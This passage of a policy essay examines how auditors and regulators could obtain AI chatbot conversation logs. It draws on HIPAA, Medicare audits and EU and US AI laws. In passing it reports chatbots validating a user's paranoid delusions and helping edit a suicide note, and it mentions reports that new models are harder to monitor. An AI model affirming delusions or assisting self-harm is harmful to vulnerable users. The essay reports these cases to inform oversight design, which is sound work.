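Even better recruitment would miss some people. A man who still believes a chatbot has revealed his divine mission doesn't think it has harmed him. Someone who used a chatbot to write malware has good reason to keep the log private, so donations will reveal very little about deliberate misuse. Users who have deleted their chats can't donate them, and Moore and colleagues note that even the logs they received often didn't cover a user's whole history.

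An auditor could ask a random sample of users for their exports, regardless of their experience. This might work for common problems, such as wrong answers about medicines, if enough people agreed. For a harm that affects one user in 10,000, a sample of 10,000 would contain one case on average, and that person might refuse.

Moore and colleagues instead want companies to share anonymized records of harmful and borderline cases with independent researchers and public health authorities. These records would include people who never answer a survey, but this approach would depart from the patient ownership model because the developer would supply the logs without asking each user. Researchers would also need the number of ordinary conversations to calculate how often such cases occur. Copies donated by users would still help researchers check whether the developer's logs were complete.

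### Other people in the conversation

If Maria donated her chat about the sleeping pills, she would be giving away Tom's medical information along with her own. Under OpenAI's terms, users promise that they have the rights and permissions needed for what they type. Maria may have made that promise without reading it, and Tom never agreed to anything.

Medical records also contain information about other people. A patient's chart may list her mother's breast cancer and her husband's drinking, and she can still get a copy. HIPAA lets a provider refuse if the record refers to someone else and a health professional judges that access is reasonably likely to cause that person substantial harm. This works well enough because the rest of the chart is about the patient. Maria's conversation is mainly about Tom, so a rule that treated her as the record's only subject would give the decision to the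 wrong person.

Tom has few options of his own. Whether or not he has an account, he can ask OpenAI to keep information about him out of ChatGPT's answers if it is inaccurate, excessive or out of date, but that doesn't get him a copy of what his sister typed. Even if he had a right of access, he would have trouble using it, since OpenAI may know him only as "my brother Tom" in one of billions of messages. The woman in the California stalking case got further by going to court, where a judge ordered OpenAI to give her lawyers her ex-boyfriend's chat logs within days.

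The delusion researchers protected third parties by removing identifying details before analyzing the logs and by deciding not to publish them in full. An auditor could adopt the same rules. These rules would limit the damage from a donation, but they are safeguards the researchers chose themselves, and they don't require Tom's agreement.

### Logs of users who have died

The New Hampshire General Court's *Medical Records of Deceased Spouse or Next of Kin*, in force since 2018, lets relatives obtain a dead patient's records when nobody is administering the estate. The surviving spouse may request them, or the adult children if there is no spouse, or the parents if there are neither. The relative must supply a death certificate, a HIPAA authorization and a notarized affidavit, and the provider may rely on the affidavit. The provider may refuse if the patient had indicated that the relative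 shouldn't have the records. It cannot release mental health records under this rule.

Families of chatbot users have no such procedure. In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Connecticut, according to police. Her estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December, alleging that ChatGPT had validated his paranoid delusions about her (Fortune, 2025). *OpenAI, Microsoft, Sam Altman sued for wrongful death in murder-suicide case* (Axios, 2025) reports that the estate also alleges that OpenAI refuses to provide the full chat logs. The estate says in its complaint that OpenAI cites a separate confidentiality agreement, according to *Estate Sues OpenAI and Microsoft, Alleging ChatGPT Fueled Murder-Suicide* (Particle.news).

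A version of New Hampshire's rule for chatbots wouldn't have helped Adams's estate, because Adams wasn't the user. Soelberg's son might have qualified if his father left no spouse and nobody was administering his father's estate. But a matching exclusion for mental health records could have withheld the conversations about paranoia, which the lawsuit is about. A legislature that borrowed the rule would have to drop that exclusion or accept losing many of the logs most useful for studying harm.

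Email law offers another model. In *Ajemian v. Yahoo* (2017), the highest court in Massachusetts held that federal law allows, but does not require, a provider to give a dead user's emails to personal representatives who lawfully consent for him. An essay on veda.ng, a personal website, applies this decision to chatbots, along with a model state law on digital property. Under that law, a user's choice in a provider's online tool comes first, then the will, then the terms of service. According to the essay, OpenAI has no such tool for executors, and its statement that users own their content does not give a widow a way to download it.

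Laura Reiley, a journalist, found that her daughter, Sophie Rottenberg, had discussed suicidal thoughts with ChatGPT before her death in February 2025, and that ChatGPT had helped edit her suicide note. In October 2026 Reiley urged OpenAI to open dead users' conversations to researchers (Giacomazzo, 2026, *Sam Altman Blasted by Grieving Mother Over ChatGPT's Role*). This would include users whose families never looked at their chats, which would avoid some of the bias in donated logs, but it would also expose people who can no longer object. New Hampshire's provision for a patient's wishes suggests a partial solution, which is to let users choose in their settings who may read their logs after they die.

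### Whether accepting the terms is consent

A developer might answer all these difficulties by saying that users have already agreed to its terms. OpenAI made this argument after a ChatGPT user sued it in federal court in California, claiming that it had wrongly disclosed her queries to Meta and Google. According to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026), OpenAI replied in August 2026 that she had consented to its terms and privacy policy, which "expressly inform users" that it may disclose their prompts to third parties.

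If that argument works for advertising companies, it should also work for auditors, who have a better reason to read chats. But it would only protect a developer that chose to share its logs. Like a HIPAA authorization, a clause in the terms permits disclosure but doesn't require it, so an auditor couldn't use it to get logs from a developer that refused.

Other users dispute that they agreed to outside readers. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) revealed that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the answers. The contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal information first, though it admits that sensitive details can get through. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they may also see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which sometimes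 hints at where the user lives. Cox's outlet asked where OpenAI tells users about this, and the company pointed to a help page only after the story had appeared. Two users have since filed a proposed class action over the review of millions of chats by "strangers" at outside companies, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*.

Children raise a separate problem. In October 2026 a parent sued OpenAI on behalf of two children in Hawaii, aged 12 and 16, arguing that its terms are void for minors under California law. According to the complaint, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Sued in Class Action Over Children's ChatGPT Data* (2026), a child can open an account just by giving a name, claiming to be at least 13 and clicking "Continue". If the court agrees that the terms are void, developers couldn't rely on them to show that those children had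 consented to anyone reading their chats. An auditor who needed consent would then have to leave out minors, the group whose safeguards many people most want checked.

European law requires more than a clause in the terms of service, because consent under the GDPR must be specific and informed, although a company may have other legal grounds for sharing data. Constantin cites *EDPS v SRB*, a 2025 case in which the Court of Justice held that a company must tell people about recipients when it collects their data, even if the recipient couldn't identify anyone. A developer that expected audits would therefore have to tell users about them from the start.

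A HIPAA authorization is a more serious form of consent than clicking "Continue". A valid authorization describes the information, names who may disclose and receive it, states the purpose, and has an expiry date and a signature, and the patient can revoke it. A click meets hardly any of these conditions, and people often misjudge what it does. 404 Media's *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google* reports that users had set the conversations to share, including some about relationships and confidential contracts.

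Users seem to care more about safeguards such as consent than about who reads their chats. Tran and colleagues showed 300 American ChatGPT users 30 short scenarios each, which varied who received their conversations, why, and under what conditions. Advance consent and the removal of identifying details made sharing more acceptable. The recipient and the purpose had no detectable effect, even though the purposes ranged from personalized advertising to studying AI's risks to society. Auditors therefore shouldn't assume that users will welcome them because they work in the public interest.

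### Business customers and regulators

A business customer can get more information than an individual user, at least about its own product. Contracts, rather than OpenAI's *Privacy Policy*, govern the content that OpenAI processes for business customers, and a large customer can negotiate its contract. It can also keep its own record of every prompt and answer. Some developers send back safety data too. Microsoft's Azure service, for example, returns its filter's severity ratings with the model's response.

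Unlike donations, this gives the customer a full set of conversations, both harmless and harmful. If the chain of clinics kept all 200,000 conversations from its symptom checker, an auditor could draw a random sample and estimate how often the answers were dangerous. The estimate would apply only to that product and the chain's patients. The clinics would need a legal basis for showing patients' conversations to the auditor, and they might hesitate to expose their own mistakes. They wouldn't have the developer's internal review notes unless the contract provided for them.

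A regulator could represent all users at once, so it wouldn't depend on who volunteers. Without special powers, though, it faces the same rules as other officials. OpenAI (2025) requires government requests to come through compulsory legal process, such as a subpoena, that identifies the accounts, the kinds of records and the period. A regulator that wants 10,000 random conversations about medicines can't identify the accounts, because it doesn't know whose conversations they are.

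A legislature could empower the regulator to demand such samples and pass them to an auditor, who would have to keep them confidential. The regulator would then have oversight access, as a hospital inspector does.

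## How health law lets inspectors and researchers see records without consent

A hospital inspector in New Hampshire can read patients' charts without their consent, even though state law makes the information in those charts the patients' property. The HIPAA Privacy Rule allows this because it lists situations in which a provider may disclose records without the patient's permission. Under that list, in eCFR's *Uses and disclosures for which an authorization or opportunity to agree*, access depends on who wants the records and why, not on who owns them.

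Together with two related provisions, the list gives outsiders four main routes to patients' records.

| Route | Who uses it | Who decides | Names and other direct identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health oversight, 164.512(d) | Government agencies and their contractors | The agency, if another law compels disclosure | Usually left in |
| Research under a waiver, 164.512(i) | Researchers | A review board, then the provider | Left in if the study needs them |
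| Limited data set, 164.514(e) | Mostly researchers and public health bodies | The provider, by contract | Removed |
| Business associate, 164.504(e) | Companies that work for the provider | The provider, by contract | Left in if the job needs them |

### Oversight agencies

A health oversight agency is a public authority with legal power to supervise health care, benefit programs such as Medicare, or businesses that must meet health-related standards. The definition in 45 CFR 164.501 includes private contractors working for such an authority. These agencies may receive identifiable records for audits, inspections, licensing decisions and fraud investigations without permission from the patient or a judge.

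HIPAA permits this disclosure but does not require it, so an agency needs some other law to compel a hospital that refuses. An agency also cannot rely on this permission to investigate a patient over something unrelated to health care or health benefits.

The hospital must also disclose only the "minimum necessary," which Oklahoma State University describes to its researchers as the least information reasonably needed for the purpose. For example, an inspector checking whether nurses record allergies shouldn't receive psychiatric histories. But in practice the agency largely sets its own limit, because a hospital may rely on a public official's statement that a request meets this standard, and the standard doesn't apply when another law requires the disclosure.

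A matching AI rule would let a regulator, or an auditor under contract to one, demand the logs needed to check a developer's compliance. The minimum necessary standard would be hard to apply to logs. An inspector checking allergy records knows which part of the chart to request, but an auditor looking for harmful answers that a classifier missed may need thousands of complete conversations.

### What inspectors may do with what they find

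Someone who reads hundreds of charts for billing errors may also learn that a patient sells drugs. HIPAA binds hospitals and insurers but not the federal officials who receive records from them. President Clinton addressed this gap in December 2000 with Executive Order 13181, *To Protect the Privacy of Protected Health Information in Oversight Investigations* (Federal Register, 2000).

Under the order, federal investigators need the Deputy Attorney General's approval to use information found during health oversight against the patient in an unrelated case. The Deputy Attorney General may approve only if the public interest clearly outweighs the potential harm to the patient, to the doctor-patient relationship and to treatment. The Justice Department must also report to the president each year on how many requests it received and their outcomes.

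An older statute required a judge to find good cause before investigators could use some of these records against a patient. The order set a higher standard and covered more records, but it left the decision to a senior official in the department that prosecutes federal crimes. Patients can't enforce the order in court, and any president could revoke it.

An equivalent rule for AI would stop the police from using audited conversations against the people who wrote them. It would protect Maria, but it would work less well for the users auditors may worry about most. A Medicare audit examines the hospital, and the patient is usually a bystander. But if an auditor is checking whether a developer's safeguards catch people who are building weapons, a user who got past them is directly relevant to the audit. A ban on "unrelated" use wouldn't protect him, and many people would say it shouldn't. A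 legislature would have to decide in advance which crimes an auditor may or must report. It would also have to bind private auditors, since Clinton's order applies only to the government.

### Research under a waiver

Researchers can obtain identifiable records without consent if an institutional review board (a committee that reviews research on people) or a privacy board waives the requirement. The board must find that the study poses no more than minimal risk to privacy, and that the researchers could not practicably do it without the waiver or without the records. The researchers need plans to protect identifiers and to destroy them as early as possible, and they must promise in writing not to reuse the records or pass them on, with a few exceptions.

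A privacy board needs only one member with no ties to the hospital or the researchers, but members with a conflict of interest can't take part in a review. The hospital may still refuse access after the board has approved it.

Two simpler procedures don't require a board's approval. A researcher planning a study may read identifiable records as long as she removes nothing from the hospital. She may also obtain dead patients' records by stating that she needs them for research on people who have died, though the hospital may ask for proof of death. Laura Reiley wants OpenAI to do something similar with dead users' conversations, although a developer often won't know which of its users have died.

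For AI logs, an independent board could approve an audit plan, and the developer would then have to supply the records. The practicability condition fits well, because asking each user for consent would bring back the bias of donated logs. The hospital's right to refuse is a poor model, because a hospital usually has little to fear from a study of its patients' diabetes, while an AI developer would be deciding whether to admit auditors who might criticize it. HIPAA also defines research as work designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge, and an audit of one company's safeguards might not qualify.

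### Limited data sets and data use agreements

A provider can share records without the board's approval if it removes direct identifiers, such as names, street addresses, telephone numbers and record numbers. The resulting limited data set may still contain treatment dates, towns and ZIP codes. As HHS explains in its guidance for researchers, the provider and the recipient must first sign a data use agreement that sets out the permitted uses.

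The recipient must promise not to identify or contact the patients and must hold subcontractors to the same terms, according to NIH (2019), the US government's medical research agency. A provider that learns of a pattern of serious breaches must try to correct it and, if that fails, stop sending data and notify HHS. A recipient that HIPAA itself covers, such as another hospital, also violates the Privacy Rule when it breaks the agreement. Any other recipient mainly risks losing the data and being sued for breach of contract.

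A developer could likewise remove the account fields from its logs and have the auditor promise not to identify or contact anyone. But removing Maria's email address would leave the sentence she typed about Tom in the log. The threat of losing access to data, which deters researchers, would also work badly here because a developer might be glad of an excuse to cut off an auditor. Somebody other than the developer should therefore decide whether the auditor has broken the agreement. The ban on contact would also need an exception, or at least a way to pass on warnings, as AISI had to do after its July incident.

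### Contractors

Hospitals also share records with companies that do work for them, such as billing firms, lawyers and accreditation bodies. HIPAA calls these business associates. Each must sign a contract limiting what it does with the records, and HHS can penalize it directly for violations. The definition in the Code of Federal Regulations (2018) includes subcontractors that handle records for a business associate.

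Business associate contracts are the closest health care comes to current AI audits, in which a developer hires the auditor and grants access by contract. A similar law for AI would set minimum terms for these contracts and let a regulator fine an auditor that leaked conversations. But a business associate works for the custodian, and an auditor must be able to report findings the custodian would rather keep quiet. HIPAA partly addresses this problem in 45 CFR 164.502(j), which lets a business associate give records to an oversight agency if it believes in good faith that the provider is breaking the law. A contract for an AI audit could include the same exception, but the law would need to name an agency to receive the logs.

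### What patients can learn about disclosures

Patients can ask who outside the hospital has received their records. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Accounting of disclosures of protected health information* (2020) requires the provider to list the date, the recipient, what it disclosed and why, for disclosures in the previous six years. The provider has 60 days to reply and can extend that once by 30 days. The first list in any 12 months is free.

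The HIPAA Journal's *HIPAA Disclosure Accounting* says the exceptions make it hard to know which disclosures a provider must list. The provider may leave out limited data sets, disclosures the patient authorized, and disclosures for treatment, payment or its own operations. It must list disclosures to oversight agencies, but an agency can have it withhold them for a period if telling the patient would probably impede the agency's work. For a study of 50 or more people done under a waiver of patient authorization, the provider can instead supply a description of the study and a statement that the patient's record "may or may not" have been part of it.

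AI users could have a similar right to learn which auditors had received their conversations. But to tell Maria exactly which auditors had received hers, the developer would have to keep a link between her account and the audit sample, which removing identifiers is meant to break. A notice like the one for large studies would not need that link. The developer could tell every user that an auditor had drawn 10,000 conversations about medicines in March, without recording whose they were.

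### A Medicare audit from request to report

Suppose a hospital in Concord bills Medicare for far more knee injections than similar hospitals do. Private contractors review claims for Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for people aged 65 and over. Their procedures are in the *Medicare Program Integrity Manual* (2024) from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare.

The contractor chooses the sample, typically 20 to 40 claims. It writes to the hospital to explain why it was selected, including how the hospital's billing differs from that of its peers. The letter also gives the documents required, the deadline, and the consequences of not sending them. Medicare contractors commonly allow 45 days, according to *Documentation Requests*, a guide from the contractor Noridian. The contractor may request only the documents it needs for a decision, but these can include notes from before and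 after the injection.

The hospital sends physicians' notes, test results and orders by mail, fax, disc or a secure electronic system. These records identify the patients because the reviewer has to match each chart to a claim. If the hospital sends nothing, the contractor denies the claim under the Social Security Act, which bars Medicare from paying providers that haven't supplied the necessary information.

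Licensed nurses, therapists or physicians judge whether each treatment was medically necessary, and the contractor keeps a copy of each reviewer's license. For claims that Medicare has already paid, the contractor has 60 days from receiving the records to send its findings. The hospital can supply missing documents, and it can appeal a denial to an administrative law judge and beyond. If the hospital still makes too many errors after three rounds of review and training, the contractor refers it to CMS, which can order a check of every claim before payment or revoke the hospital's right to bill Medicare. The contractor keeps the charts after it finishes, for a period that depends on its contract and on any order to preserve records for litigation.

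Larger audits by HHS's Office of Inspector General end in a public report. For HHS OIG's *Sarasota Memorial Hospital Received at Least $12.1 Million in Medicare Overpayments*, auditors reviewed 100 claims from 2020 and 2021 at a hospital with many high-risk claims. They found errors in 26, with net overpayments of $272,364, and used these to estimate the total in the title. The reports can also include a hospital's objections. HHS OIG's *Medicare Hospital Provider Compliance Audit*, for example, includes the hospital's comments on whether admissions were medically necessary, along with the auditors' replies. But an audit finding doesn't guarantee repayment. When HHS OIG followed up on 12 hospital audits, it couldn't verify that some hospitals had repaid the money because CMS gave incomplete answers.

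In an AI version of a Medicare audit, a regulator's contractor would choose conversations, send the developer a request explaining why it wants them, and publish its findings with the developer's objections. This method would be easier to copy than the conditions that make it work. Hospitals submit claims to Medicare to get paid, so the auditor has a list it can use to name the charts it wants and notice if one is missing. AI developers don't submit a list of conversations to anyone. Medicare can also withhold payment from hospitals, whereas most of a developer's revenue doesn't come from its regulator.

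Hospitals do not choose or pay the Medicare contractors that audit them, whereas AI developers often choose and pay their auditors, which gives those auditors a reason to be lenient. One kind of Medicare contractor, the recovery auditor, has a different bias because it earns a share of the improper payments it finds. Recovery auditors also pay hospitals for copies of records, at 12 or 15 cents a page up to a limit of $15 or $27 a record in the manual's August 2024 text. No license or professional duty yet binds AI developers' auditors as it binds a nurse, who could lose her livelihood for gossiping about a patient's chart.

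### Inspectors of clinical trials

In a drug trial, doctors copy results from patients' charts onto forms for the drug company, which uses them to seek approval. Inspectors from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may visit the hospital and compare the forms with the original charts. Under 21 CFR 312.68, the doctor must let them read and copy the records. The doctor need not reveal patients' names unless particular cases need closer study or the inspectors suspect that the records are false. Patients learn from the consent form that the FDA may inspect their records, so they accept inspection as a condition of joining the trial.

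An AI auditor could similarly visit a developer and check its published safety figures against the original logs. The FDA's comparison is informative partly because the drug company compiles the results but the hospital keeps the charts, so a false result often wouldn't match them. An AI developer produces both the logs and the safety figures, so agreement between them proves less. The check would be stronger if a second party also held the logs, such as a business customer that keeps its own copies.

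### When the government asked for redacted abortion records

An outsider can comply with HIPAA and still not get patients' records. In 2003 Congress banned a method of late-term abortion, finding that it was never medically necessary. Several doctors challenged the ban in court, and Attorney General John Ashcroft subpoenaed their patients' records to dispute their claims. According to the Petrie-Flom Center (2023), a health law center at Harvard, 38 members of Congress accused him of a "fishing expedition".

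In one subpoena, the government sought about 45 records from Northwestern Memorial Hospital in Chicago, where Cassing Hammond, one of the doctors, worked. The government agreed to accept the records with all identifying details removed. It also had a protective order limiting their use and an order from the New York trial judge authorizing their release. A federal appeals court still refused to enforce the subpoena.

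In *Northwestern Memorial Hospital v. John Ashcroft*, Posner (2004) held for the majority that HIPAA sets a procedure for obtaining records in litigation but doesn't give hospitals a privilege to withhold them. He also declined to create a privilege for abortion records. The government still lost, under the ordinary rule that a court may cancel a subpoena whose burden outweighs its benefit.

The burden fell mostly on the patients. Posner thought they would reasonably doubt that redaction could hide their identities, because acquaintances or "skillful 'Googlers'" might recognize a woman from her medical and sexual history. The government had also at first reserved the right to seek their names later. Posner argued that strangers reading such a record would invade a patient's privacy even if nobody could identify her. He compared it to strangers abroad viewing nude photographs of a woman they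 will never meet. Patients might also lose confidence in the hospital.

On the other side, Posner found little benefit. Despite repeated questions, the government's lawyer could not explain convincingly what the records would prove. Posner wrote that the government could have asked for the hospital's statistics or compared a random sample of records from several sources to find out whether the method was ever necessary.

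Posner's colleague Daniel Manion dissented on this point. He argued that under HIPAA nobody has a privacy interest in properly redacted records, and that the protective order would have kept these from the public. He also thought the records mattered a great deal. Hammond claimed that patients with certain conditions needed the banned method, and the government had requested those patients' records, whichever method he had used. If he had often used another method for them, his practice would contradict his testimony. Manion added that the government couldn't say exactly what the records contained because it hadn't seen them.

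Other judges were more willing to admit such evidence. The Department of Justice announced on the day of the ruling that the New York trial judge had ordered another hospital to produce its redacted records by the following Monday.

A rule for AI logs based on Posner's opinion would require an auditor to state the question the logs will answer, and to use statistics instead if statistics would answer it equally well. This seems reasonable for estimating how often a chatbot gives dangerous advice about medicines. Manion's objection is stronger when the auditor is looking for failures that nobody has described yet. Anthropic held transcripts of its January incident for months without knowing it, so an outsider could hardly have specified what to look for.

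The court also let Northwestern argue for its patients' privacy. The hospital wasn't a party to the New York case, and the government wasn't accusing it of anything. But a developer that withheld logs from an auditor on its users' behalf would also be protecting itself from the audit.

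## What access AI laws and agreements now give auditors and regulators

Hospital inspectors can read charts because one law names their agency and another requires the hospital to comply. The European Union now has a similar arrangement for AI. A law that took effect in July 2026 lets the AI Office, a department of the European Commission, copy a chatbot developer's records and appoint outside auditors to help examine them, though the office has begun with requests for information. American AI laws rely mostly on reports that developers write themselves, and developers still largely decide what outside auditors in the United States may read.

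| Instrument | Who may ask | For which records | On what showing | Confidentiality | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 21 | National authorities | Automatic logs of high-risk systems | A reasoned request | Official secrecy under Article 78 | No, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 75a | AI Office, with auditors it appoints | Data and records on systems built on the developer's own model | A stated purpose | Use only for the AI Act's purposes | Amending law in force since July 2026, but high-risk duties come later |
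| EU AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 | European Commission | Information about general-purpose models, and the models themselves | Need to assess compliance or systemic risk | Official secrecy under Article 78 | Yes, with enforcement since August 2, 2026 |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 37 | Auditor the company hires | All relevant data and premises | None, the audit is annual | Professional secrecy | Yes, but for ChatGPT from January 2027 |
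| EU Digital Services Act, Article 40(4) | Vetted researchers, through a regulator | Data for studying systemic risks | A necessary and proportionate project | Researchers must show they can protect the data | Yes, but for ChatGPT from January 2027 |
| California SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | State agencies, which receive reports | Incident reports the developer writes | A critical safety incident | California exempts reports from its public-records law | California yes, New York from January 1, 2027 |
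| Illinois SB 315 | Auditor the developer hires | Materials reasonably necessary for the audit | None, the audit is annual | The developer's own rules | Audits start in 2028 |
| White House Accord | Auditor the company hires | The published deadlines name none | None, the Accord is voluntary | A matter for the contract | Signed, with auditors due by December 31 |
| Federal Trade Commission orders | The Commission | Written answers about companion chatbots | None, beyond its power to study an industry | Federal law protects trade secrets | Issued in September 2025 |

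### Logs of high-risk systems

Article 21 is the part of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, that most resembles New Hampshire patients' right to a copy of their records on request, except that an official makes the request. Under the Act's 2024 text, hosted by the Emerging Technology Observatory, a company that supplies a high-risk AI system must give a national authority access to the system's automatic logs upon a "reasoned request". High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants, score borrowers or help run critical infrastructure.

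Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically while they run. Article 19 requires the supplier to keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for a business that uses the system.

An authority can get only the logs that the supplier controls. If the chain of clinics from the earlier example built its symptom checker on another company's model, the chain would probably count as the supplier of the finished system. It would then have to hand over its logs, but this article wouldn't require the model's developer to hand over anything.

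The logs may also contain less than an auditor needs. Article 12 requires them to record events that help identify risks and monitor the system, and it specifies their contents in detail only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. A supplier could argue that a list of times, versions and errors is enough, but anyone looking for harmful answers would need the text of the answers.

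These duties don't apply yet, because the EU postponed them in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that amends the AI Act. FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation, gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for high-risk AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. The symptom checker would probably belong to the second group. Maria's chatbot would belong to neither, because a general assistant doesn't become high-risk when somebody asks it about medication.

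### The AI Office's power to inspect

The omnibus also gave the AI Office stronger powers over chatbots like Maria's. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) makes the office the only supervisor of systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model (one that can do many kinds of task), such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Some uses are exempt from this arrangement, including law enforcement and the courts. A national authority that suspects one of these chatbots breaks the rules can ask the office to step in, and the office has four months to say whether it will. The omnibus entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

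The new Article 75a sets out how the office gets information. The office can send a simple request, which the company may ignore, although the office can fine it for a false or misleading answer. If the office makes the request by formal decision, the company must reply. The office must state its purpose and specify what it wants. It needs reasonable grounds for suspicion to open a formal investigation, but it may use its powers before opening one.

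Officials can also inspect remotely or at the company's premises in the EU. They may examine and copy data and other records, question staff, and seal offices or files during the inspection. Where national law requires a judge's permission to enter, the judge checks that the measures are not arbitrary or excessive but may not review whether the inspection is necessary. A company that refuses an inspection ordered by decision can owe up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it continues to refuse, which is up to €5 million a day for a company with an annual turnover of €36.5 billion.

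The office may appoint independent outside auditors to assist it. They would be in much the same position as Medicare's contractors, since the regulator, not the developer, chooses them. If the office finds a violation, it can recover its supervision costs from the company. It can also order a company to keep data needed to check compliance, so a developer couldn't let relevant conversations expire during an inquiry.

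The office may use information it collects under Article 75a only for the purposes of the AI Act. This rule appears stricter than President Clinton's order on health records, because no senior official can approve an exception. It would keep Maria's conversation from a prosecutor but, read literally, would also protect a user who had got help with a weapon.

The greatest limit on these powers is that the office can use them only to check compliance with the AI Act, which has few rules for ordinary chatbots. The developer must make clear that users are dealing with a machine and avoid the practices the Act bans, which include certain kinds of manipulation that cause significant harm. An inquiry into delusional spirals might fit under that ban. An inquiry into how often a chatbot gives wrong advice about medicines probably wouldn't be covered unless it concerned the model's systemic risks,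 for which the Act has separate rules.

### What the Commission has asked for so far

Those separate rules apply to general-purpose models, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. Article 91 lets it demand a developer's documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance. Under Article 92, the Commission or independent experts it appoints may evaluate the model through an API or the source code. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

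A request for "further information" could presumably cover deployment logs. Article 92 would add little for an auditor who wants those logs, because access to a model allows tests of its capabilities but doesn't reveal how it behaved in past use.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Each was titled "Simple request for information", and developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's commissioner for technology, described some of the contents in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how much access developers give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Virkkunen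 didn't name the recipients. If a company fails to answer, the Commission can send a second request and then impose a fine.

These questions are useful, but as Virkkunen described them, they call for the developer's account of its monitoring, while an auditor would want the records that the monitoring produced. The same is true of the next round of questions. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their recent safety incidents, including how many there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are getting harder to monitor. It was still gathering answers in late November.

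A developer can honestly miscount incidents. If asked at the start of August 2026, Anthropic would have said three, because it had not yet found the fourth. To catch such an error, the Commission would need to search the transcripts itself or see how the company had searched them.

In an open letter that Uuk summarizes, The Future Society, other European groups, and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell pointed out that the Act's most demanding obligations rest on what developers declare about themselves. They urged EU leaders to build the capacity to verify those claims and to follow the requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines.

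### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms, gives access rights to auditors and researchers as well as officials. Its strictest duties apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on August 31, 2026, and OpenAI must comply by January 2027, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*.

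Under Article 37, a designated company must pay for an independent audit every year. It must give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises, answer the auditor's questions, and not try to influence the result. The auditor must observe professional secrecy, even after the audit ends. The company picks the auditor, but it can't choose a firm that has recently sold it other services related to the audit, or agree to a fee that depends on the outcome. As written, this is the broadest access any law in the table gives a private auditor. ChatGPT's first audit will probably not be due until early 2028.

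Under Article 40(4), researchers can apply for data through a national regulator, which for OpenAI would be Ireland's. They must show that they are independent of commercial interests, can keep the data secure, and need it to study systemic risks in the EU or the company's efforts to reduce them. The regulator then sends the company a reasoned request. The company has 15 days to object that it doesn't have the data or that disclosure would seriously endanger security or trade secrets. If it objects, it must propose another way to meet the request.

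This procedure resembles research under a HIPAA waiver, except that a hospital may refuse an approved study, while a company under the DSA can only negotiate the form of access. AlgorithmWatch, a European research and advocacy group, is already using the procedure to study whether Google's AI-written search summaries draw readers away from news sites, according to *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026).

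It is uncertain whether the procedure will cover ordinary ChatGPT conversations. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine because 159.1 million people in the EU use its search function. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that much of what people do with ChatGPT involves no search. They see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess, but this remains unsettled.

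Suppose a ChatGPT user in Lisbon asks what Maria asked. If ChatGPT searches the web for nearby clinics, as Maria's chatbot did, the DSA probably covers the exchange. If it answers from memory, OpenAI could argue that the DSA doesn't. If that argument succeeded, a researcher studying dangerous advice about pills would receive a sample missing most of the ordinary chats. Article 40(12) gives a wider group of researchers access to publicly accessible data, which excludes private chats.

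### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks explaining how they will assess and limit catastrophic risks. These developers must also write and submit their own reports of critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Neither law requires an independent audit, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes, and neither sets up anything like a hospital inspection.

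Most harms that users suffer are also too small for these laws to cover. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A chatbot that mishandled conversations like Maria's every day would not meet that definition. Users in New York and Illinois could not sue under their state's act to find out more, because both acts expressly rule out private lawsuits, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

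Employees may be a better source in some states. In California or Illinois, an employee who has read the logs can report a danger and receive legal protection. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that Illinois also requires the largest developers to run an anonymous internal reporting process, and that New York's act has no whistleblower provisions.

Illinois's SB 315 is the first US law to require outside audits of AI developers. The audit requirement applies to companies that develop frontier models, the most capable ones, and earned more than $500 million in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). From January 1, 2028, or 90 days after first qualifying if that is later, each must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor checks whether the developer complies with the act and assesses the internal controls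 meant to ensure compliance, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

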